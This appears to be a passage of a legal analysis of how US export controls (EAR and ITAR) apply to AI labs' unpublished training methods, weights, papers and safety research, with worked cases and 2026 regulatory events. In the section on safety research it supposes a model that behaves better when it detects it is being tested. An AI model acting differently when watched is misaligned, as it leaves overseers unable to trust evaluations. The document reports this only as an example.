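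If the company showed the method to a foreign researcher during the secret year without the licence it needed, lifting the restrictions later probably does not excuse that violation, even though the company could now post the same information on its website. The note applies "once" the restrictions have gone, which suggests that it does not cover earlier releases, and BIS has not said that lifting restrictions excuses them. BIS treats a decision to restrict research as having no effect on past exports, and it would be natural to treat a decision to release it the same way.

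A company's researchers may also be free to publish a method that no one intends to publish, perhaps because a newer technique has replaced it. BIS's answer to the laser scientist suggests that the exclusion still would not apply. The simplest remedy is to post the method online, since the rule on published information doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

### Secret tools in open projects

The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology supplied so that the research can happen, as another note to paragraph (a) makes explicit. In its 2015 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed "information, equipment, or software" as examples of such inputs, with an exception for inputs that came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters objected that this arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. BIS replaced the proposed language with a simpler note but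 kept the principle.

Suppose an AI company invites a doctoral student from Brazil to study how its model represents grammar, and she is free to publish everything she finds. To run her experiments, she has to read the source code of the company's secret training system. Her findings are outside the EAR, but the source code is not, so the company makes a deemed export to Brazil when she reads the code.

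On a similar question, BIS says that foreign graduate students in university laboratories need no licence if the research is fundamental and any information released to the researchers "is also intended to be published".

The student could avoid much of the problem by using the system without seeing how it works. BIS explains in its guidance on biological research that a foreign national does not receive controlled technology merely by working with a controlled pathogen or operating controlled equipment. By the same reasoning, the student could send experiments to the model through an interface that reveals neither its code nor its design. She would lose the exclusion's protection only for secrets she was shown, such as an engineer's explanation of why the training system behaves as it does.

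### How far an AI company can rely on it

An AI company's best argument starts with its field, because machine learning researchers publish a great deal. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a paper on European law, describes releasing code and models alongside a submitted paper as the recommended standard practice, and says that NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, encourages this. If "ordinarily" refers to the habits of a field, machine learning easily qualifies.

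The company can also point out that BIS applies the same test to every type of institution, and applies it to each project and even to each part of a project. A company can therefore keep its best training recipe secret and still have a team that does fundamental research on another subject. For example, a group might study why models make certain errors, under a charter that gives members permission in advance to publish anything they find, subject only to a short patent check and a check for secrets that other teams have supplied. The group's unpublished findings would have a strong claim to be outside the EAR, and its foreign members could discuss them freely with the rest of the team.

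This argument doesn't apply to the training document. Paragraph (c) requires both conditions, so research in an open field still doesn't qualify if the researchers have accepted a restriction. The field may also be the wrong comparison. BIS distinguishes fundamental research from "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization", and working out how to train a company's next commercial model looks a lot like industrial development. The conference evidence covers only work that people chose to submit, so it cannot show how much they withhold. Even according to the paper on European law, researchers can do the core research without uploading the code and models.

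*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about tests of whether AI models could help make biological weapons. It argued that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results usually would not qualify for the exclusions, because the information must be generally available to the public. This overstates the EAR's requirement for fundamental research, since unpublished results can qualify. But a test report that the company plans to keep confidential doesn't meet the actual requirement either.

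Claiming the exclusion for a secret method may also conflict with a company's trade secret claims. To sue a departing employee for taking a trade secret, the company has to show that it tried to keep the information secret, which is hard to reconcile with telling BIS that it intended to publish the method.

The exclusion is useful to an AI company for projects it genuinely opened to publication in advance. It is a poor defence for know-how the company has kept back, and a worse one if the company waits until BIS asks about a release to look for evidence that it intended to publish.

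### The narrower rule for weapons

The rules are even stricter for a company that works on military technology. The ITAR treats fundamental research as "public domain" information only if it takes place "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022). A company's own laboratory cannot meet this condition, even if it publishes everything. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* identifies this as a major difference from the EAR, which allows the research to take place elsewhere.

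The ITAR are also stricter with universities. A university loses the exclusion if the government funds the research and imposes specific controls on access or dissemination, or if the university accepts other restrictions on publishing the results. The University of South Florida warns that unpublished results, even of fundamental research, may not count as public domain unless the responsible federal agency has approved their unlimited release. The ITAR's definition of the public domain as information "which is published" helps to explain this. Discussing a planned paper is therefore riskier when its subject is a weapon covered by the ITAR than when the EAR apply.

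In 2015 the two departments published parallel proposals to align their definitions. Eleven commenters complained that the different standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult. The State Department postponed its part when BIS issued the final EAR rule in 2016, and the ITAR still contained the university requirement in February 2026.

The ITAR rarely apply to AI training methods, since most have nothing to do with weapons, but they can apply when a company tests what its models know. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American evaluator who shares a testing protocol with a British employee of an AI company. If the protocol reveals how to turn anthrax spores into a weapon, the ITAR may control it. The company could not call the work fundamental research under the ITAR, even if it planned to publish the whole protocol.

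## What AI labs no longer publish and how each kind of knowledge stands

The leading AI developers used to explain in some detail how they built their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mix of text used to train it. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Competition is a proprietary reason, so the fundamental research exclusion could hardly cover what OpenAI left out.

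### How much less developers disclose

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had long published its research openly, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this was changing. The lab now held some papers back for six months and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) specifies that the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI. It also quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google published the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, in 2017.

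The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their description of the policy doesn't show how many papers the lab held back. For the export rules, the approval requirement matters more than the embargo because a manager can refuse to approve a paper, while an embargo ends by itself.

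A method that DeepMind researchers devise and keep in London may be outside the EAR, since it is not in the United States and not necessarily of US origin. If someone copies it to a server in California, it becomes subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the best measurements of what AI companies disclose about their main models. This third edition of the study scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the company built the model, including its data, computing, training stages and code, 30 cover the model itself, and the other 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, who compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

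The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points in the last year, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Of the six companies assessed in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last.

Part of the fall may be due to Wan and colleagues rewriting the indicators for 2025. The 2024 average was also unusually high because companies could earn points by disclosing new facts in their reports to the researchers. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top scorers. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about, and both bear directly on training know-how.

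Companies that release model weights can still disclose little about their methods. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta released the weights of the models scored in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but averaged only 30. IBM and AI21 Labs also released weights and averaged 81. The type of customer a company serves is a better predictor of its openness. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points on the index as the rest for disclosing how they built their models.

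These scores are partly out of date because newer models have overtaken most of those assessed, which included Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The scores also don't count research papers, so a company could publish hundreds on other subjects and still score badly. The Index is therefore good evidence that labs keep their training recipes secret, but poor evidence about the rest of their research.

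Safety reports have sometimes come late as well. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the model card had still not appeared a week after a Google spokesperson called it "forthcoming". OpenAI had been weeks late with a similar report for its Deep Research product. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over the Gemini release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). These delays matter less for export law because such reports contain little technology.

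In 2026 AI companies began to publish much more of what their models discover. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems and released its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In the summer it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which it used an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). So AI companies may well be publishing more research overall, even as they disclose less about how they build the models that produce it.

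### Which exclusion fits which knowledge

The exclusions apply to each piece of knowledge separately, so one lab will hold material of every status. The table shows the likely status of each kind of knowledge at a lab in the United States whose researchers need permission to publish.

| Kind of knowledge | Published information (734.7) | Fundamental research (734.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Yes, for what they disclose | Not needed |
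| Papers held for some months | Not until release or submission | Probably not during the hold, but yes once it ends if the research was fundamental |
| Training recipes | No | No |
| Experimental results | Only those the lab has released | Only from projects that the lab has opened to publication |
| Failed experiments | Rarely | Rarely, because few people intend to publish them |
| Internal code | Only source code the lab has released | Only code from open projects |
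| Weights | Yes, if anyone can download them | Very unlikely for a closed commercial model |
| Safety research on an unreleased model | Only the released findings | Plausible for findings, but not for secrets about the model |

If neither exclusion applies, the knowledge is subject to the EAR, but the control list and any special order determine whether sharing it requires a licence.

A paper counts as published once its authors submit it to a journal, even if review takes eight months, but not while their employer holds it back to keep a competitive lead. A fixed embargo seems to count as a restriction until it ends, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows results to qualify once restrictions "have expired". A company might argue instead that such an embargo is only a delay, since the old bar on proprietary delay, still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), is gone.

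Training recipes are the clearest case of knowledge that neither exclusion covers, although they may contain little that is new. A recipe might combine twenty techniques, all from published papers, and an engineer can explain the published version of any of them to a foreign colleague. But nobody has published which twenty the lab chose out of several hundred, the order in which it applies them, or which settings work on a very large model, and much of the recipe's value may be in those choices.

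Experimental results vary more in whether they count as technology. A test score, like those in a system card, probably doesn't. A chart of how the score changed with the mix of training data is much more likely to count, because people can learn something from it about how to build a better model.

The results of failed experiments are valuable because a rival who knows that an idea failed can avoid spending millions of dollars on it. These results could qualify for the exclusion as by-products of an open project, but the team would have trouble showing that it intended to publish them, because hardly anyone writes up failures. The team could solve this problem by posting its full experiment log alongside the paper.

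Releasing code publishes only the released version, and a lab's internal copy soon differs from it. If a lab releases its training library in June and improves its own copy in July, an engineer who shows the July changes to a foreign colleague is disclosing unpublished source code.

Private changes to public weights raise the same issue. If an American company downloads an open-weight Chinese model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private, only the original weights are published. When BIS tried to control weights in 2025, its rule covered a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Section 734.7 has no such threshold, so even brief extra training produces unpublished weights.

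Safety research on an unreleased model is harder to classify because it mixes findings that a lab often wants to publish with facts that it wants to keep secret. Suppose a team discovers that a model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. If the team has advance permission to publish what it learns, the finding can qualify as fundamental research. But explaining this behavior may require knowing how the company trained the model, and that information was secret before the project began. A technique for making the model behave more honestly is both a safety result and a training method. If the company decides to keep the technique secret, its safety purpose doesn't bring it within either exclusion.

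Labs often hold safety findings until the day they release the model. If the team is not allowed to publish earlier, its findings are probably subject to the EAR until then, even if everyone involved is sure the lab will publish them.

### One training method from January to October

A method's status can change several times in a year. Suppose a team at the San Francisco company finds in January that repeating a small set of difficult examples near the end of training cuts the cost of a run by a tenth.

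The method's status in January depends on whether the team was already free to publish its findings when it made the discovery. If the team could publish whatever it found, and meant to, the method is outside the EAR from the first day. This assumes that the work counts as fundamental research rather than industrial development, which BIS might dispute for a method that makes commercial training cheaper. If managers can refuse permission to publish for competitive reasons, the method is probably subject to the EAR from the first day. This is uncertain because BIS's answers support different conclusions about whether a review requirement has that effect before anyone has refused.

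In February the team posts a description of the method on the company's internal network, where the Indian researcher reads it. Posting it there doesn't change whether the method is subject to the EAR, because several thousand employees bound by confidentiality agreements are not the public. If the method was already subject to the EAR, the company makes a deemed export to India when she reads the page, and an ordinary export to Britain when a colleague in its London office reads it. If the team was free to publish and the research was fundamental, neither counts as an export.

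In March a manager marks the page confidential. The method is now subject to the EAR, even if the team had been free to publish it until then. The decision to restrict the method changes its legal status, and the label is only evidence of that decision. It is weak evidence if the company's software stamps "confidential" on every page. If executives had agreed by email in February to keep the method secret, the status changed in February, possibly before the Indian researcher read the page.

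Her reading in February remains lawful if the method was excluded at the time, and remembering it is not an export. The law is less clear about whether she can open the same page again in April to check a number. The March decision affects only later exports, and BIS doesn't say whether showing someone information she has already seen counts as an export. A cautious company would assume that it does. Anything colleagues have added to the page since March is certainly new to her, so this uncertainty doesn't apply to it.

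In September the company approves a paper on the method. If the approval is unconditional and the research was fundamental to begin with, the method is no longer subject to the EAR from that day, and the team can discuss it with foreign colleagues before the paper appears. But the approval may be conditional, for instance on waiting until the company launches its next model, in which case a restriction remains. The rule that restores the exclusion also applies only to results of fundamental research, so if BIS regarded the January work as industrial development, the method would stay subject to the EAR until the company published the paper.

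In October the company posts the paper on its website. Everything in the paper is now published, which settles the argument over what kind of research it was. But the improved version the team developed over the summer is still secret. And if the company needed a licence in April and didn't have one, publishing the paper in October probably doesn't excuse that.

A company that wants to rely on the exclusions needs to know several dates. The date of the paper is the easiest to establish. It is harder to show when the researchers became free to publish, and harder still to show when someone decided they could not publish.

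### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI created a case of mixed status in October 2026 by publishing mathematical results but keeping the model to itself. It had begun training the new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October it released the results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

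The manuscripts are published, since anyone can read them in an online repository. Many come with public files in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). Withdrawal is unlikely to put them back under the EAR, since the public has already had access to them and OpenAI said every earlier version would stay public.

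Most of the manuscripts probably never needed an exclusion, because they aren't technology. A proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, for example, doesn't obviously help anyone make anything. But one of OpenAI's ten results from the summer was in lattice cryptography, a branch of mathematics behind some newer encryption methods, and a result like that could bear on a product.

If any result was technology, the weeks before the release matter, because OpenAI's foreign staff could have read an unpublished proof in September. OpenAI would have had a good argument that the results were fundamental research, because mathematicians ordinarily publish their proofs and public evidence suggests that OpenAI intended to publish these. In September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, described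 its task as advising OpenAI on how to release "a large number of significant results".

The argument is weaker on the requirement that the researchers also be free to publish, because an employee who posted a proof on her own in mid-September might have been in trouble. OpenAI could reply that it had already decided to release the proofs and was choosing how. BIS's published answers don't address the difference between deciding whether to release results and deciding how, and they were written for results that people had found. When a model finds a proof from a single prompt, the "researchers" are presumably the employees who ran it.

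OpenAI disclosed far less about the work behind the proofs. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI had asked labs to give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result, as well as the number of problems of similar difficulty that the models had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, estimates of the computing used and some statistics on the number of attempts. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems. These published facts reveal little about how to build such a model, and the number of attempts doesn't show what went wrong in the failed ones.

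Neither exclusion covers the model itself. Its weights and training methods are unpublished, and OpenAI has shown no sign of intending to publish them. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but the weights will stay secret if it releases the model as an online service. The mathematics the model produced also doesn't bring the model under the fundamental research exclusion, because that exclusion covers the results of research and not the secret tools used to produce them.

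The mathematicians objected to this arrangement. AGMAI asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models and warned of "a two-tier system" in which labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI went ahead, arguing that it has to test its unreleased models on hard scientific problems to build better tools for scientists quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports the same defence.

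That defence matters for export controls because it describes the mathematics as a test of a product under development. Each run of the model gave OpenAI a proof, or a failed attempt at one, and information about where the model is strong and where it needs more training. Mathematicians now have the proofs. Developers use the information about the model to build the next one, and whatever OpenAI has kept of it is ordinary unpublished know-how, subject to the EAR like the training document in San Francisco.

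## Which closed training know-how is on a control list

The San Francisco company's secret training document is subject to the EAR, but the company doesn't necessarily need a licence before its Indian researcher reads it. It normally needs one only if the document falls under a control list entry that applies to India, or if the recipient or use is restricted. Neither condition seems to hold for a document on training an ordinary language model.

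### The class for everything else

If no entry on the list describes the document, it is EAR99, the residual class. A company can send EAR99 technology to most countries, and show it to most foreign staff, without a licence from BIS. BIS lists items by what they are and what they can do, not by how valuable or secret they are. A training method that saves a company $100 million a year may therefore be EAR99, while the plans for an outdated machine tool may need a licence because the tool is listed.

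### Technology of what?

In a control number such as 4E001, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The other letters are A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials and D for software. Most E entries cover technology for the "development", "production" or "use" of things in the other groups, so anyone classifying a training document has to work out which listed thing it helps people to make or run.

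Part 772 of the EAR defines "development" as every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing, so a lab's experiments on a new model would qualify. It defines "production" as the later stages, such as manufacture, assembly and quality assurance.

"Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads the "and" literally, so information must cover all six to count as "use" technology, unless an entry provides otherwise. The general definition of technology lists the same activities with an "or". A guide that only explains how to operate a machine is therefore technology, but an entry that covers "use" technology usually won't cover it.

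The list also limits most of these entries to technology that is "required" for the listed item, meaning only the part that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In the definition's example, a product is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding technique D raises that to 400 MHz or more. Only D is "required", so only D is controlled along with the product.

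Like this example, a secret training recipe often combines many published techniques with one or two unpublished ones that account for its advantage. But the list sets no performance level for language models, so the secret technique can't be "required" to reach one. In its January 2025 rule on AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as software programs. The software on the list mostly does particular jobs, such as designing or controlling listed equipment, and an ordinary language model isn't built for any of them.

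An older entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers", but language models don't seem to fit the definition. The EAR define neural computers as devices whose hardware can change the weights and number of its own connections in response to earlier data. A language model's weights are stored in a file, and the model runs on ordinary chips.

### Entries that reach part of a lab's work

A lab that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, has technology that is clearly on the control list. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing the advanced chips in 3A090, and 4E001 covers technology for the computers in 4A090 that contain them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 version of 3A090, the simplest test is whether a chip has a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, a measure that combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Exporting technology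 for designing a chip that reaches that level requires a licence for some countries.

Know-how about training on such chips is harder to classify. It includes how to keep 100,000 of them busy for months and how to restart a run after some fail. 3E001 doesn't cover it, because that entry is limited to development and production. 4E001 also covers the "use" of listed computers, but managing a training run involves only operation and perhaps some maintenance, not all six activities that "use" requires. A full service manual from a lab that builds its own machines might cover all six.

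Cybersecurity work is more likely to be controlled. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to extract data, alter it or run outside instructions. If a lab's security team writes down how to build a working exploit that does this, those notes may well be on the list. The entry excludes information shared to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and a licence exception covers many of the remaining transfers.

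The rules are less clear when a lab trains a model to write the exploits. The training recipe explains how to build a tool that then writes intrusion software, so it is one step removed from 4E001.c. However, 4D004 covers software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, which might include a model trained only for that purpose. If it does, 4E001 would also cover the technology for developing that model. The case for placing a general-purpose model outside 4D004 is much stronger, even if the model is good at hacking, because its developer designed it for many other tasks. These entries come from a 2013 international agreement whose drafters did not have such models in mind.

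Control list entry 5E002 covers technology for encryption products, so it could apply to a lab's own design for protecting its weights. But the ENC exception lets US companies share most encryption technology with their foreign employees for internal work, except nationals of a few embargoed countries. 5E002 also covers technology for codebreaking tools. A lab whose model found a new attack on a cipher and turned it into a working program would have to check the entry closely.

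Controls are stricter in biology and chemistry. 1E001 covers technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins, and its licence requirement applies to every country. AI companies come across such information when they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Suppose a biologist writes reference answers on growing a listed bacterium, including the unpublished details that make the process work, so that the company can grade its model's replies. 1E001 probably covers those answers. They would keep that classification if the company put them in a training set to teach the model what to refuse, but this would not bring the training method under 1E001.

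None of these entries covers a better mix of training text, a cheaper training schedule or a new way of rewarding good answers. Ordinary language-model training know-how therefore falls under EAR99. BIS had to write a new entry in 2025 to control the most advanced models, which supports this reading.

### The entry for closed weights

That entry was 4E091, which controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 15 January 2025 as part of its AI diffusion framework. BIS counted any later fine-tuning towards the total, but not collecting and sorting the data. The threshold could also rise, because a closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computing than it would take to match the best published model. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

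The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, except those for the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. An exception allowed many transfers to companies based in those places without a licence. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had produced on chips subject to the EAR. It imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an online service.

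The deemed export rule covers technology, and BIS had classed weights as technology. An AI company could hardly function if its own engineers needed licences to handle its weights, so BIS added an exemption for staff. The main licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 partners. The Indian researcher in San Francisco could have worked on the weights without a licence. But BIS stated the exemption only for its "regional stability" control. The entry also carried an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian colleague might still have needed a licence.

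BIS said it chose to control weights but not methods because architectures and supporting code were often already public, or were easier to reverse-engineer than new weights were to train. It also reasoned that an adversary who obtained the architecture and code would still need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was controlling separately, to train a working model.

This reasoning treats computing power as the main obstacle, but another passage in the same rule complicates it. To explain why closed models were ahead of open ones, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "proprietary algorithmic advances" that gave their developers more capability from the same computing power. BIS had therefore recognized that this kind of closed training know-how could partly substitute for chips, but it left the know-how off the control list.

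The methods did not come under control indirectly either. 4E001 covers technology for the computers and software listed in groups 4A and 4D, but BIS had put weights in group 4E, so on its wording 4E001 did not cover the technology for making them. Even while 4E091 was in the regulations, a company could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to Brazil but not to send the methods used to train it.

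In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the framework. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule removing it took effect. In that rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS stated that the framework "has never been enforced" and that the rule formalised the rescission announced earlier. Some accounts nevertheless date the entry's rescission to May 2025, while others describe BIS as only declining to enforce it from then on. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. The entry was therefore on the control list for 22 months but was never enforced.

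### Uses and users that need a licence anyway

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Several of its prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. If a company knows that a foreign customer will use its training method to help design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, it will generally need a licence, even if the method is ordinary. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. A similar rule covers military intelligence agencies in China and some other countries.

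The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations it names. For most of them, BIS requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR. An American lab would need a licence to email an EAR99 training recipe to a listed Chinese company, even if it could send the same file to an unlisted Chinese company without one. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending these restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until the suspension ends, a lab dealing with a listed company's subsidiary has to check whether the subsidiary is itself on the list.

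Some rules of this kind are narrower. In 2020, BIS widened its restriction on exports for military use in China but applied it only to certain items that have their own control numbers, so it did not cover EAR99 technology.

In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS explained how its end-use rules apply to AI training. It warned that companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo might train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier may need a licence to sell advanced chips to a cloud provider if the supplier knows that the provider will train a model for one of these purposes on behalf of such a company. A US person (a citizen, permanent resident or US company, among others) may also need a licence to support the training.

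The statement is mostly about chips, but the part on US persons could also cover know-how. The underlying rule restricts support for the named end uses even when nothing subject to the EAR is transferred. An American engineer who took a contract to advise on a training run for a Chinese intelligence agency could therefore need a licence even if every technique she recommended came from a published paper. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research take information outside the EAR, but they don't authorise her work.

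None of this applies to the researcher in San Francisco. She is reading an EAR99 document to do her job at an American company, and neither she nor her employer is on a restricted list. The company has made a deemed export to India, but it needs no licence unless the government has sent it an is-informed letter, which can impose a licence requirement on unlisted technology.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

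The rule that removed 4E091 also introduced new controls. It is mainly about hardware, though its wording makes it sound closer to AI models than it is. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as addressing remote access to advanced chips and servers.

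Chinese companies had been able to rent chips they could not buy. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule restricts the supply of chips to the data centres that rent them out. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold in 3A090, or fewer chips if they are more powerful.

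Morrison Foerster describes the new section as covering the listed chips and computers along with "associated software and technology". This appears to mean the know-how behind the hardware, not what a customer computes on it. The same applies to the related technology covered by a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A lab that designs chips with a partner in Malaysia has to take account of that requirement, although recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

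BIS's summary of the rule contains no new control on model weights or training methods. The main change for models was the removal of the only control list entry that had named their weights. The rule still makes it harder for a Chinese developer to use an American training method at full scale, since the developer needs somewhere to run it.

### How training know-how could join the list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that now underlies the EAR, set up a procedure for controlling new technologies. Section 1758 requires the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would actually limit the technology's spread. They must also allow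 public comment. Once they have identified a technology, BIS must control it, at least by requiring licences for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

AI was a candidate for control from the start. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields in its notice *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. One field was "artificial intelligence and machine learning technology", and its examples included neural networks, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. A control list entry that broad would have covered most of what an AI company knows.

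BIS added in the notice that it was not trying to extend its jurisdiction to technologies outside the EAR, such as fundamental research. This should reassure companies less than it reassured universities, because a secret training method is already subject to the EAR and BIS could list it without changing either exclusion. The exclusions would still limit the entry, which would no longer cover a method once a company published it.

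BIS has used its powers to list technologies much narrower than the whole AI category, and two of those entries suggest what a control on training know-how might look like. In 2021 it listed software for DNA synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data (2D352). In September 2024 it listed technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new type of transistor (3E905). That entry covers know-how for a way of making chips, whether or not the resulting chip is listed for its performance. BIS also let companies keep sharing the technology with foreign staff they already employed. It could treat a way of training models similarly.

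In 2012 BIS created a temporary category, 0Y521, for urgent cases. The Y stands for any of the five letters, so training know-how would go under 0E521. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, BIS can add an item because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Each entry lasts for a year unless BIS extends it, and requires a licence for every country except Canada.

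BIS has already used this category for machine learning. In January 2020 it listed software that helps analysts find objects in satellite images and other geospatial data, and it renewed the entry the following year. The entry covered only software that let a user mark examples of an object, train a deep neural network on them, and then use the network to find more. It did not cover general programs for training neural networks or the methods behind the listed software.

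The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to use either route. The 2018 Act also gives it a general power to maintain the control list, and BIS notes that it can make such changes in a final rule without first asking for comments. It did much the same with 4E091, which took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. China has gone further in one respect, because its draft list includes training know-how itself.

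Wording the entry would be harder than issuing it. BIS could define weights by the number of operations used to train them, but a training method has no such number. BIS could instead control technology "required" for training models above a certain amount of computing. But as in the example of the 400 MHz product, a technique that also works below the threshold isn't peculiarly responsible for crossing it. Most good training techniques improve small models as well as large ones, so they might escape such an entry. BIS would then have to describe the techniques themselves, which it can't do without knowing what they are, and the companies have kept them secret.

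## How the government can require a licence for an unlisted model

The San Francisco company can show its Indian researcher an EAR99 training document without a licence, but the Commerce Department could require one by sending the company an "is-informed letter". Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, even if the published rules don't require one, and the department doesn't have to add anything to the control list first. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic such a letter about two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

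### How is-informed letters work

Several sections of Part 744 of the EAR, which covers restricted uses and users, allow BIS to require a licence for an unlisted model, and each has its own test. Commerce relied on section 744.22(b) against Anthropic. Under that section, BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve military-intelligence purposes there. BIS doesn't have to show that the exporter knew about the risk.

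The letter goes privately to the company and binds it immediately, without public notice or a chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that wider public restrictions often follow. Nvidia received letters about its sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

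A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, try to persuade Commerce to narrow or withdraw the requirement, or sue. Suing is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. The company would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and would have to obey the letter in the meantime or risk prosecution. Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster and better results by negotiating too.

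### Three letters in 18 days

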